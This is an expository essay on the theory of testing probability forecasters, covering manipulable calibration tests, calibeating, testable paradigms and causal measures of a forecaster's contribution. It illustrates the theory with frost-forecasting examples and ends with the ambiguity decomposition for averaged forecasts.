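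Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a simple example of a test that an ignorant forecaster can pass. Suppose the road department checks only that the average forecast over the winter is close to the share of nights that froze. The forecaster says 50% on the first night. After that he says 100% whenever his forecasts add up to less than the number of frosts so far, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals then always differ by exactly 0.5. After 100 nights his average forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency of frost, whatever the weather did. If the nights were like tosses of a fair coin, his Brier loss would be about 0.5, twice the loss from saying 50% every night.

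### Calibration without knowledge

A calibration test is stricter, because how often it freezes has to match the forecast separately for each probability the forecaster uses. No fixed rule for turning past weather into tonight's forecast is guaranteed to pass. If it froze exactly on the nights when the forecast chance of freezing was below 50%, every forecast would be off by at least 50 percentage points.

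Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can get around this by randomizing. Each night he draws his forecast at random, with odds that depend on the record so far, and in the long run he is calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. The weather may even depend on his earlier forecasts and tonight's odds, but not on tonight's draw. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), several journals rejected the paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and it appeared seven years after the technical report.

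Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, explain the result by forecast-hedging, which means choosing each forecast so that new errors tend to offset old ones. Suppose the forecaster uses multiples of 10%. On the nights when he said 60%, there has been one more frost than his forecasts implied, and on the nights when he said 70%, there have been two fewer. Tonight he says 60% with probability two thirds and 70% with probability one third. A frost would add to the surplus if he says 60% and reduce the shortfall if he says 70%, and a mild night would do the reverse. Because he uses each forecast in inverse proportion to its error, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel whether or not there is a frost. He can always find such a pair of neighbouring forecasts, or one with no error, because there can't be a shortfall of frosts at 0% or a surplus at 100%.

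He doesn't predict anything by doing this, and Foster and Hart suggest "backcasting" as a better name. Hart shows that $N^3$ nights are enough to guarantee an expected calibration error of at most $1/N$, where the error is the average absolute difference between forecasts and frequencies. Getting the expected error down to 10 percentage points therefore takes at most 1,000 nights, and getting it down to 5 points takes at most 8,000.

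Good calibration is weak evidence of knowledge, even when the record is long. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight published a chart showing that 107,962 forecasts of 10% had come true 9% of the time. Foster and Hart think such charts, and the calibration of superforecasters, should surprise nobody because calibration is so easy to achieve. They don't claim that these forecasters hedge on purpose, though they think it would be interesting to check whether current errors balance past ones.

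Experts can exploit a calibration test too. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an expert who knows the true probabilities but has her own interest in what the listener decides. Her forecasts have to be right on average, but they may be less informative than the true probabilities. Suppose half the nights have a 60% chance of frost and half have a 10% chance, and the department sends out the trucks when the forecast is 35% or more. The forecaster wants the trucks to go out because her brother drives one. With honest forecasts, they would go out on half the nights. If she says 35% every night, she is still perfectly calibrated, and the trucks always go out.

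### The general theorem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that ignorant forecasters can pass many tests besides calibration. A law is a rule that gives a probability to every possible sequence of outcomes. Suppose a test ends after a finite number of outcomes and, whichever law is true, an expert who reports it passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. Then a forecaster who knows nothing about the true law has a random strategy that passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on every sequence. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, proved a version for tests that require a complete law at the start and can pass a forecaster only after a finite number of outcomes. In these tests, the ignorant forecaster can bring his probability of passing as close to $1-\varepsilon$ as he likes.

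The proof has four steps.

1. Treat the test as a game against nature. Nature picks a law, the forecaster picks a report, and his payoff is the probability of passing.
2. Suppose he could see nature's choice first. He would report that law and pass with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Nature gains nothing by choosing among several laws at random, because a mixture of laws is also a law, and he could report the mixture.
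3. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, a player in a finite game of this kind can guarantee himself as much by committing to a random strategy in advance as by moving second. So there is a single random mixture of reports that passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ against every law.
4. One thing nature can do is to make a particular sequence certain. The mixture therefore passes with that probability on every sequence.

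The third step is valid here because the players may randomize and have finitely many options. A later theorem by Ky Fan extends it to many games with infinitely many options. This kind of inference is not valid in general, since, as Hart points out, every child has a mother but nobody is the mother of all children. The argument proves that a passing strategy exists but does not identify one.

Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, gives an example in which the strategy is easy to see. The tester picks a benchmark law $Q$ that gives every history some probability. The forecaster reports a law $P$ and passes if the history $\omega$ that occurs was more likely under his law than under the benchmark:

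$$P(\omega) > Q(\omega).$$

This is equivalent to requiring a lower total logarithmic loss than the benchmark's. Suppose the outcomes are ten nights of frost or no frost, and the benchmark treats them as tosses of a fair coin, giving each of the 1,024 possible histories probability 1/1,024. The strategist picks one history at random, gives it probability zero, and spreads its probability evenly over the others, raising each to 1/1,023. He fails only if the history he picked occurs. Because he picked it at random, his chance of passing is 1,023/1,024, or 99.9%, whatever the weather. With any other benchmark, he divides the remaining probabilities by $1-Q(\omega^*)$, where $Q(\omega^*)$ is the benchmark's probability for the history he picked, and his chance of passing is at least as high.

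His forecasts for each night are mostly very close to 50%. They move away from 50% only if the weather keeps following the history he picked. If it has followed that history for nine nights, he says it cannot do so on the tenth.

When the forecaster passes, his total logarithmic loss over the ten nights is only about 0.001 lower than the benchmark's, and when he fails it is infinite. The tester could demand a bigger margin, for example that the history be 20 times as likely under $P$ as under $Q$. Since the probabilities in $P$ add up to 1, the histories that meet this demand have a total probability of less than 5% under $Q$. So if the benchmark is the true law, no strategy passes more than 5% of the time. But an expert who knew that the benchmark was true, and said so, would never pass. With finite data, the tester can't design a test that an ignorant forecaster might fail and that also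 passes a truthful expert under every law.

### Why a low Brier loss is harder to fake

The theorem applies to pass-or-fail tests that assume nothing about the world, and it doesn't show that an ignorant forecaster can get a low Brier loss. It doesn't cover a rule such as "pass if the average loss is below 0.20", because an expert who correctly gave 50% to tosses of a fair coin would fail. An ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing under that rule either, because he has a method for bringing his calibration score close to zero but no such method for his refinement score.

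A tester may lose this protection if she tries to be fair to forecasters who face hard questions. Suppose she compares a forecaster's actual loss with the loss his own forecasts imply, which is the average of $p(1-p)$. Every honest expert passes this test over a long record, so the theorem applies. A forecaster who becomes calibrated by randomizing also passes, because when he forecasts $p$, the event happens with a frequency close to $p$, and his average loss on those forecasts is close to $p(1-p)$.

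The theorem also assumes that the forecaster knows how the tester will judge him. Olszewski and Sandroni show that even if the tester chooses at random among tests that use only the forecasts actually made, an ignorant forecaster who knows each test's chance of being chosen can still pass with high probability. But no strategy passes all such tests at once, and Lance Fortnow and Vohra have described a test that takes a great deal of computation to manipulate. The ignorant forecaster's predictions need only have the properties that his test checks, and may stay far from the right probabilities. An evaluator who later examines the same record for something the forecaster didn't expect may therefore catch him.

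### Beating an expert with her own forecasts

Foster and Hart recommend testing experts by the Brier loss instead of by calibration, because knowledge is reflected in refinement. But someone who knows nothing about the weather can have a lower Brier loss than an expert if he sees her forecasts before he files his own. He looks up the earlier nights on which she gave the same forecast as tonight, and gives the share of those nights that froze as his own forecast. Foster and Hart call this calibeating, because he beats her by her calibration score.

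After $t$ nights, if the expert has used $m$ different forecasts and her refinement score is $R$, his average Brier loss is at most

$$R + m\,\frac{\ln t+1}{t}.$$

Her own loss is $R$ plus her calibration score, so his loss is lower than hers whenever she is miscalibrated and the record is long enough. Forecaster C from the earlier example has a loss of 0.20, of which 0.16 is refinement. After 400 nights, the copier's loss is guaranteed by the formula to be at most 0.195, and if the nights are independent it would typically be about 0.165. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses both the weather and the expert's forecasts. The copier doesn't need her probabilities, and it would be enough if she called some nights red and the others blue.

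The method gains no advantage over an expert who is already calibrated, like forecaster E. It also fails if the expert almost never repeats a forecast, because the copier then has no earlier nights with the same forecast to look up. No method can guarantee a loss below the expert's refinement score.

Two papers from 2026 extend the result. *Calibeating Made Simple*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, proves that calibeating is as hard as a standard machine learning problem, in which a learner tries to do nearly as well as the best constant forecast in hindsight. The copier can run a separate learner for each forecast the expert uses. He can also follow $N$ experts and nearly match the one with the lowest refinement score. Under the Brier or logarithmic rule, this adds an amount to his total loss that grows in proportion to $\ln N$, so going from ten experts to a thousand only triples that amount.

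In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart show that forecasts calibrated in the quadratic sense have a vanishing calibration score under every bounded proper rule. Calibeating under one rule does not generally guarantee calibeating under another, because proper rules can rank forecasts differently by refinement. Reporting past frequencies still works for every proper rule whose losses never change abruptly as the forecast changes. To calibeat under all bounded proper rules, the copier has to group the nights by his own forecast as well as the expert's, and calibeat the combined grouping.

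A copier can therefore outscore an expert without knowing more than she does. His lead over her measures only how poorly the probabilities she gave matched how often the events happened.

### Restricting what the forecaster may say

The second step of the proof requires that the forecaster be free to report any mixture of laws, and Pomatto removes that freedom. The tester starts from a set of laws that she considers possible, which he calls a paradigm, and rejects any report outside it. A paradigm is testable if some finite test almost always passes an expert who reports the true law, while for every strategy of an ignorant forecaster there is a law in the paradigm under which he almost always fails. Pomatto proves that a paradigm is testable exactly when some mixture of its laws, or of limits of such laws, is almost perfectly distinguishable from each single law in it. Nature can then draw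 a law from this mixture, and the forecaster can't pass by reporting the mixture itself because it lies outside the paradigm.

Suppose the department knows that each night freezes independently with the same unknown probability, and the forecaster has to name that probability. The benchmark is an equal mixture of all probabilities from 0 to 1. Over 100 nights, the mixture makes every number of frosts from 0 to 100 equally likely. A forecaster passes if his forecast gives the observed number a higher chance than the benchmark's 1/101. If he says 30%, he passes when there are 21 to 39 frosts, which happens about 96% of the time if 30% is correct. Whatever probability a guesser names, he passes for at most 21 of the 101 possible totals, so there must be some true probability of frost under which he passes no more than about 21% of the time. With 10,000 nights, that limit falls to about 3%, while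 the expert's chance of passing rises above 99%.

The strategist defeated this same comparison earlier by removing one history from the benchmark and reporting the rest, and the test works now only because he can't do that. Pomatto also proves that, for a given amount of data and a given chance of passing the expert, some likelihood comparison of this form is at least as hard to manipulate as any other test.

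Under this restriction, an informed expert whose law lies outside the paradigm fails at once, however good her forecasts are. Olszewski and Sandroni object that if the tester knew the nights were independent with a constant probability, she could estimate that probability from the record without hiring anyone. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) finds a strong connection of this kind between the conditions under which Bayesian learning leads to accurate opinions and those under which a tester can discredit strategic experts. The test is still useful when the tester needs the answer before the data come in, for instance if she must decide this autumn how much salt to buy.

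Not every restriction is enough. Pomatto shows that the set of Markov processes, in which tomorrow's chances depend only on today's outcome, is testable. The set of laws within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of a baseline law is not, although economists often describe uncertainty about a model in that way. The set of exchangeable laws, under which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability, is also difficult to test because it contains the equal mixture from the frost example, which an ignorant forecaster could report. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) proves that such a forecaster can manipulate any test of this set on finite data, and constructs one that he can't manipulate on infinite data.

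### Asking about nights that never happen

A tester who refuses to assume anything about the weather can also demand a complete law in advance, with a probability of frost for each night after every possible history of earlier nights. For ten nights that means 1,023 probabilities instead of ten, and for 30 nights more than a billion. Most of them concern histories that never occur, so no outcome will test them directly.

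Olszewski and Sandroni prove that these extra forecasts are necessary. If a test passes the true law and uses only the forecasts along the history that occurred, an ignorant forecaster can pass it, even with unlimited data. In their second paper, they construct a test that uses the whole law and that he can't manipulate. It rejects each law on a very small set of sequences, scattered so that some lie close to every possible sequence. Because the set is so small, a sequence generated by the true law almost never falls in that law's own set. But the sets are spread so widely that, however he randomizes over laws, there are sequences on which nearly every law he might draw fails.

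The paper acknowledges that this gives the tester little. It does not claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail, or that a law which passes must resemble the truth. For any finite list of laws, an ignorant forecaster can pass with a probability close to 1 under every law on the list. The sequences on which the forecaster fails form a large set in a topological sense, but a set can be large in that sense and still have a low probability.

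The result matters more if failure is expensive. Suppose the tester pays one unit for a law and charges ten if the law fails the test, and the test passes the true law 95% of the time. An expert expects $1 - 10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$ and signs the contract. If the test is manipulable, an ignorant forecaster can expect the same 0.5 and also signs. If he can't manipulate it and judges every strategy by its worst case, he refuses. Olszewski and Sandroni concede that a less pessimistic charlatan may accept anyway. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) drops the pass-or-fail test and looks only at who accepts a contract whose payments depend on the outcome. In that model the expert doesn't know the odds yet but can learn them, which makes the contract worth more to him at the beliefs where he would be least willing to sign. The tester can then design terms that the expert accepts and a charlatan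 refuses.

### Testing forecasters against each other

The tester also needs no assumptions about the weather if she has several forecasters and one of them is informed. Suppose one forecaster reports the true law $P$ and another reports $Q$. Under $P$, the expected value of $Q(\omega)/P(\omega)$ is at most 1, so the ratio has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. Since $\ln 20$ is about 3.0, the ignorant forecaster has at most a 5% chance of leading by 3 or more in total logarithmic loss. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) reports a result of this type from the earlier literature, that either the test identifies the informed expert or the other expert's forecasts are close to hers. If both forecasters are ignorant, the comparison still produces a leader, but his lead is not evidence that he knows the law.

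Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed another way to use several forecasters, called cross-calibration. The tester groups nights by the combination of forecasts given and checks each forecaster's calibration within each group. Suppose it freezes on half the nights in a city. An ignorant forecaster says 50% every night, while an expert correctly says 90% on half the nights and 10% on the others. Tested alone, the ignorant forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. But on the nights when the expert says 90%, it freezes 90% of the time, so the ignorant forecaster's 50% is off by 40 percentage points.

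The expert passes this test whatever strategies the others use. When an expert is present, the laws under which an ignorant forecaster has any chance of passing form a small set, again only in the topological sense. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) notes that cross-calibration gives each forecaster a separate verdict and doesn't rank them, so several may pass. A forecaster who copies the expert's reports will pass, because his forecasts never differ from hers and so are calibrated on every group of nights where hers are.

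## Causal contribution and why scores do not identify it

Suppose the road department employs an expert and someone who copies her forecasts. How much the department would lose by dismissing one of them depends on who copies whom and on what it would do afterwards. Their records are identical and don't show either of these things.

The causal contribution of a component is the joint system's expected loss with the component removed, minus its expected loss with the component present:

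$$C = E[L \mid do(\text{removed})] - E[L \mid do(\text{present})].$$

A positive value means the component helps. "Present" means the system runs as it usually does, so a tool that people consult only once a week still counts as present.

The effect of removing a component depends on what replaces it. The road forecaster has an average loss of 0.06 in a city where half the nights freeze. If the department would use the base rate without her, its loss would rise to 0.25, so her contribution is 0.19. If it would use a free television forecast with a loss of 0.07, her contribution is 0.01. Competence doesn't determine contribution either. Someone who knows nothing about weather contributes 0.18 by passing the television forecast on to a department that would otherwise use the base rate.

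Removing a forecaster may also change how the rest of the system behaves. A colleague who relied on her has to make his own forecast, and that forecast is part of the effect of removing her. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (2026), which traces changes in the scores of alarm systems, therefore replaces one mechanism and lets the change spread through the others, instead of blanking out a single input. This requires modularity, which means that the colleague's forecasts may change but the way he turns information into a forecast must stay the same.

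### Observing and intervening

The symbol $do$ comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. $P(Y \mid X=x)$ is the probability of $Y$ among cases in which $X$ happened to equal $x$. $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$ is the probability of $Y$ if someone outside the system sets $X$ to $x$ in every case, regardless of what would otherwise have determined $X$.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented drug that lowers overall survival, even though patients who take it survive more often than those who don't. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to the disease. All resistant patients survive if they take the drug, and 70% survive without it. Of the other patients, none survive with the drug and 30% survive without it. Doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients have. As a result, 74% of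 the patients who took the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But if everyone had to take it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody could, 40% would.

Neither comparison gives the drug's contribution as defined above. With the doctors prescribing as they do, 44% of all patients survive, which is 4 percentage points more than if the drug did not exist. The drug would harm the average patient, but the doctors give it mainly to people it helps. Similarly, a forecasting tool can forecast worse than its users overall and still make a positive contribution, because they know when to consult it.

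Bareinboim and colleagues derive all these figures from a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes, together with probabilities for the background factors. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant. They use such a model to answer questions at three levels, which they call seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns associations in passively collected data, doing concerns the effects of interventions, and imagining concerns how a case that has already happened would have turned out under different conditions, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with the drug.

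Their causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every causal model, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the next level open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability zero of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing. For any causal model, there is another that produces the same passive data but responds differently to some intervention. If variables in the first model affect one another, the second can reproduce all the associations with a single hidden factor that drives every variable. If no variable in the first model affects another, the second adds an effect that leaves no trace in the data.

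A quantity is identified if every causal model that fits the data and the stated assumptions gives it the same value. Under the theorem, passive data can support causal conclusions, but only when combined with assumptions about the mechanisms. These assumptions can't be derived from the data. Bareinboim and colleagues devote the second half of their chapter to assumptions that make such conclusions possible.

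### Two worlds with the same record

Average losses, calibration and refinement scores, skill scores and rankings are all calculated from forecasts and outcomes, so their long-run values depend only on the joint distribution of those forecasts and outcomes. Two causal models with the same joint distribution therefore have the same long-run scores under every scoring rule. If a component's contribution differs between the two models, no formula that uses only scores can give the correct contribution in both.

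Such a pair is easy to construct. Each evening a model and a person both forecast frost, and the person's figure goes to the road department. On half the evenings the pressure chart shows a cold front, and 80% of those nights freeze. Of the remaining nights, 20% freeze. The model's forecast is 80% or 20% accordingly, and the person always gives the same figure as the model. Over a long period the nights divide as follows:

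| Both forecasts | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% of nights | 10% of nights |
| 20% | 10% of nights | 40% of nights |

The model and the person are both perfectly calibrated. Each has an expected Brier loss of $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$ and an expected logarithmic loss of 0.50.

In world 1, the person can't read a pressure chart. She copies the model's figure, and without it she would say 50% every evening. Removing the model would raise the Brier loss to 0.25, so the model contributes $0.25-0.16 = 0.09$.

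In world 2, the person reads the chart herself, arrives at the same figure as the model, and never uses the model's forecast. Removing the model would change nothing, so its contribution is 0.

The table is the same in both worlds, so every score computed from it is too. A regression that predicts frost from both forecasts wouldn't distinguish the worlds either, because the two forecast columns are identical.

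The scores only loosely limit the model's possible contribution. The loss is 0.16 with the model running and could be anything from 0 to 1 without it, so the contribution lies between −0.16 and 0.84. It is negative if the model has replaced a better source. For example, if the person would phone a colleague who always knows the answer were the model's figure not on her screen, the model raises the loss by 0.16.

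The record doesn't even show how the department combines the two forecasts. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) studies combination rules that return the shared forecast whenever the person and the model agree. Examples include averaging the two forecasts, always following the person, and always following the model. If the person and the model never disagree, all such rules produce the same forecasts.

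The argument doesn't depend on perfect agreement. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no variables in a chain, which we can read as three forecasters who each call "frost" or "no frost". In the first version, the first forecaster calls at random, the second copies the first, and the third copies the second. In the second version, the third forecaster calls at random, the second copies the third, and the first copies the second. If each copyist errs 10% of the time, both versions produce the same frequencies for all eight combinations of calls. But if someone forces the first forecaster to call "frost", the third calls "frost" 82% of the time in the first version and 50% in the second.

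### Redundancy

A component can also have a good score but contribute nothing if something else would replace it. Suppose the person in world 1 has two models that read the same chart, and she copies whichever forecast arrives first. If one model fails, she copies the other, and the loss stays at 0.16. If both fail, the loss rises to 0.25. Each model's contribution is therefore 0, but the pair's is 0.09, so a manager who cancelled both subscriptions because neither model contributed anything would raise the loss by 0.09.

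Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, describe redundancy among reviewers in an accounting system run by their employer, Docyt. A model proposes a category for each transaction, and a bookkeeper confirms or corrects it. The model learns from these reviews, in effect by majority vote among the people who have reviewed the same kind of transaction for the same business. Over six months, 483 reviewers made 541,621 reviews and confirmed the model's proposal 71% of the time. Good reviewers tend to agree on the right category, so leaving one out rarely changes the majority.

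Sinha and Pandey estimated how much individual reviewers mattered by retraining a copy of the model on the work of different groups of reviewers. The estimates were unrelated to any measure of a reviewer's quality and weakly related to the number of reviews (a correlation of 0.24). Sinha and Pandey conclude that an individual's causal value is "unidentifiable" under majority voting. That term is wrong by the definition used here, because if removing a reviewer leaves nearly every majority unchanged, the reviewer's contribution is identified as close to zero.

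Larger groups had small but measurable effects. Leaving out all the reviewers who almost never correct the model lowered the rate at which people confirmed its proposals by 0.31 percentage points. Keeping only the best group raised the share of corrections that no colleague later overturned from 98.4% to 99.0%. These figures come from retraining on old records, so they don't reflect how the remaining reviewers might have acted differently with fewer colleagues. A correction also counts as right if other reviewers let it stand, which is a weaker test than independent verification.

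### Synergy

Components that score no better than chance alone can be indispensable together. Suppose a stairwell light has one switch at the top and one at the bottom, and is on when exactly one of them is up. Each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. A forecaster who sees only the top switch can do no better than to forecast a 50% chance that the light is on, which gives her a Brier loss of 0.25. A colleague who sees only the bottom switch has the same loss. If they tell each other what they see, they know whether the light is on, and their joint loss is 0.

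Removing either forecaster would raise the loss back to 0.25, so each contributes 0.25. But individually, each scores the same as someone who can see neither switch. An evaluator who dismissed everyone whose forecasts were no better than the base rate would dismiss both.

The two contributions add up to 0.50, twice what the pair achieves together. For the redundant models, the individual contributions add up to 0, although the pair achieves 0.09. Removal effects generally don't sum to the joint effect, so dividing credit among several components requires an additional rule.

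### Selective use

An evaluator may try to get around these difficulties by comparing the questions on which people used a tool with the questions on which they didn't. That comparison goes wrong when people choose where to use it. Suppose half the questions are easy, with an expected loss of 0.08, and half are hard, with an expected loss of 0.22. A tool has no effect on any forecast, but people use it on 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones. The average loss with the tool is

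$$0.9 \times 0.08 + 0.1 \times 0.22 = 0.094,$$

and the average loss without it is

$$0.1 \times 0.08 + 0.9 \times 0.22 = 0.206.$$

The tool seems to cut the loss by more than half. A helpful tool can look harmful for the same reason. If a tool lowers every loss by 0.02 but people use it on 90% of the hard questions and only 10% of the easy ones, the average loss is 0.186 with the tool and 0.094 without it.

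Sinha and Pandey's accounting system would produce a pattern like the second one. They tested a rule that sends people the 20% of transactions on which the model is most likely to be wrong. On past data, reviewers had corrected the model on 92.5% of those transactions and, by the paper's other figures, on about one in ten of the rest. Under this rule, the model's error rate would be far higher on the transactions people review than on those they don't.

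Selective use has a standard remedy. The evaluator compares like with like, within each level of difficulty $z$, and then averages over all the questions:

$$E[L \mid do(\text{tool})] = \sum_z P(z)\,E[L \mid \text{tool}, z].$$

For the useless tool this gives $0.5 \times 0.08 + 0.5 \times 0.22 = 0.15$, and the corresponding sum without the tool is also 0.15, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. The formula assumes that $z$ captures everything that influences both the use of the tool and the loss. If people also tend to use the tool when they feel well informed, and nobody records this, the estimate will still be wrong. The evaluator must also classify the questions by something the tool can't affect. A question shouldn't be classified as hard because the final forecast was close to 50%, since the tool may have moved that forecast.

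### What more data, verification, timing and logs add

A longer record would not distinguish the two worlds, because it would only measure the four frequencies in the table more precisely, and the worlds agree on all four. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) examines how much information about interventions has to come from outside passive data. Knowing which variables affect which is enough if the data also contain every relevant combination of causes, a condition called positivity, but it may not be enough when several variables share hidden causes.

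Positivity fails for the model and the person. Even if the department knew that she copies the model, it has no record of an evening without the model's forecast, so it can't tell whether she would then say 50% or something better. If the model's server went down on a few evenings, her forecasts on those evenings would show which world she is in. She would say about 50% each time in world 1, and 80% or 20% in world 2. But the department would have to assume that the outages are unrelated to the weather and to whatever else she can consult. A storm that cuts off the server may also cut off her pressure chart, and then she would say 50% in either world. Withholding the model's forecast on evenings chosen by lot would ensure that its absence is unrelated to the weather.

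Perfect verification doesn't help, because the frost record in the table is already assumed to be free of errors. Better thermometers make the scores more trustworthy but add no information about where the forecasts came from.

Reliable timestamps showing that the model gave its forecast first exclude a third world, in which the person reads the chart and the model's program copies the figure she typed. The only extra assumption is that causes come before their effects. The timestamps don't show whether the person copied the model's forecast or read the chart independently, because in both worlds 1 and 2 the chart can arrive at four o'clock, the model's forecast at five and the person's at six.

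Logs of the exchange can provide more evidence. A log showing that the person opened the model's forecast fits both worlds, because in world 2 she may look at it and then disregard it. A log showing that she never opened it means that she didn't copy it that evening, although she may have learned to read charts by studying the model's forecasts last winter. The most useful log would contain her own figure from before she saw the model's. If she entered 50% and changed it to 80%, that supports a contribution of 0.09, assuming she would have sent the department 50% without the model. But people who know that help is coming may put little work into a first answer. If she would have read the chart carefully without the model, its contribution is 0, even though the log shows a change of 30 percentage points every evening.

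An evaluator with a complete log can estimate the model's contribution by deleting its forecasts and recomputing the system's output from the rest, but this is valid only if nobody else's forecast depended on the deleted ones. In world 1, the person's figures were copied from the model and remain after the deletion, so the calculation gives the model a contribution of zero when the correct value is 0.09.

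Researchers who measure human input to AI-assisted writing face a similar problem. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) recommends that anyone who reports a score for "human contribution" say whether it estimates how predictable the text is, how much meaning the person supplied, or where the text causally came from. It also recommends tying certificates of authorship to records of provenance. Such a record shows who supplied which passage, which no score computed from the finished text can show, but it does not establish what the writer would have produced alone.

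### The cause of one correct forecast

A contribution of 0.09 is an average over many evenings, but people often want to know about a single evening. For example, the trucks went out last Tuesday, the roads froze, and the council asks whether the model deserves the credit. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes general claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, from claims about actual causes, such as that David's smoking caused his cancer last year. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) calls the second kind retrospective, meaning that they concern what caused an event, given everything that happened.

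The law's usual test of causation is whether the event would have happened without the supposed cause. Suppose the department sends the trucks if either the model or the person gives at least 60%, and on Tuesday both gave 80%. Either forecast alone would have sent the trucks, so by this test neither caused them to go. Halpern and Pearl discuss a case with the same structure, in which two arsonists drop lit matches in a dry forest and either match alone would have burned it down. If the fire had needed both matches, each arsonist would have counted as a cause under the test.

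To handle overdetermined events, Halpern and Pearl allow the test to run under changed circumstances, provided the change doesn't interfere with the process that actually led to the event. If the second arsonist had stayed home, the fire would have depended on the first, so the first counts as a cause, and likewise the second. Halpern's later definition is stricter, because it allows other factors to be held fixed only at their actual values while one is tested. Neither match is then a cause by itself, but the two together are, and each is part of a cause. So the model's forecast was a cause of the trucks going out on Tuesday under the older definition, and part of a cause under the newer one.

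The two definitions also treat majority votes differently. If 17 members of a panel vote to send the trucks and two vote against, each of the 17 votes is a cause of the decision under the older definition. Under the newer one, each is only part of a cause, because eight of the 17 members would have had to switch sides to reverse the result.

In other cases, one factor produces the outcome before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Every version of the definition identifies Suzy's throw, not Billy's, as the cause, even though the bottle would have broken without her. This result requires a causal model with a variable for whose rock hit the bottle. A model that records only who threw can't distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) accept in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that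 judgments of actual causation are subjective to the extent that they depend on which variables someone chooses to include.

Suppose the department's software sends the trucks as soon as the model's alert arrives, and the person's message, which would also have sent them, always arrives a minute later. The model is then the actual cause of every dispatch, but its average contribution is zero because the trucks would have been sent anyway. Logs are more useful for identifying the actual cause than for estimating the average contribution, because they record which message triggered each dispatch.

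Even an experiment that measures the model's average effect exactly may not show whether the model was needed in a particular case. Suppose the system must forecast "frost" or "no frost", and a trial shows that it is right on 80% of evenings with the model and 50% without. The share of evenings on which it would be right with the model and wrong without it is at least 30%, the difference between the two rates, and at most 50%, because the system is wrong without the model on only half the evenings. So if the system was right last Tuesday with the model running, the probability that it would have been wrong without the model is between 37.5% and 62.5%.

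Evaluators can narrow this to a single value by assuming monotonicity, which means that the model never turns a right call into a wrong one. The probability is then 37.5%, or 50% if the person would instead have tossed a coin without the model. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which traces how language models' failures on small steps affect their final answers, does not assume monotonicity and therefore reports only lower bounds.

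An average effect of zero allows the widest range of individual effects. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a trial in which half the treated patients survive, and so do half the untreated patients. The treatment may do nothing to anyone, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. The trial's results are the same in both cases, but a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first case and would have lived without it in the second.

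## A forecaster's own score and its value to a group

When group members can't see each other's forecasts and a fixed formula combines those forecasts, an evaluator can measure one member's contribution by removing her forecasts and recomputing the group's loss. Her contribution can differ greatly from what her own score suggests.

### Why a less accurate member can help more

Suppose the road department averages $m$ forecasts $p_1,\dots,p_m$ of frost, and call the average $\bar p$. In 1994 Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published an identity for the Brier loss of such an average, now known as the ambiguity decomposition:

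$$(\bar p-y)^2=\frac1m\sum_k(p_k-y)^2-\frac1m\sum_k(p_k-\bar p)^2.$$

The squared loss of the average forecast equals the members' average loss minus their spread around that forecast. Each member's error is the sum of two parts, $p_k-y=(\bar p-y)+(p_k-\bar p)$. When we square this and average over the members, the cross term $2(\bar p-y)(p_k-\bar p)$ disappears because deviations from an average sum to zero. The members' average loss is therefore $(\bar p-y)^2$, the loss of the average forecast, plus the spread, which is the average of $(p_k-\bar p)^2$. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the same proof for weighted averages.

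The spread doesn't depend on the outcome $y$, so the department knows before nightfall how far the average forecast's loss will be below the members' average loss, though it doesn't yet know either loss.

Now take two forecasters and two nights, one frosty and one mild:

| Forecast | Frosty night | Mild night | Mean Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 0.130 |
| B | 40% | 10% | 0.185 |
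| Average of A and a copy of A | 90% | 50% | 0.130 |
| Average of A and B | 65% | 30% | 0.106 |

B is the worse forecaster, but adding him to A lowers the loss to 0.106, while adding a copy of A changes nothing. The members' average loss rises to 0.158 when B joins, but the spread of 0.051 between their forecasts more than offsets this increase. In general, if $D$ is the mean squared difference between the two sets of forecasts, B helps more than a copy of A whenever his loss exceeds hers by less than $D/2$. Here his loss exceeds hers by 0.055, and $D/2$ is 0.103.

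Disagreement alone does not make the average forecast more accurate. If B had said 10% on the frosty night and 90% on the mild one, the spread would have doubled to 0.10, but the average forecast's loss would have been 0.37.

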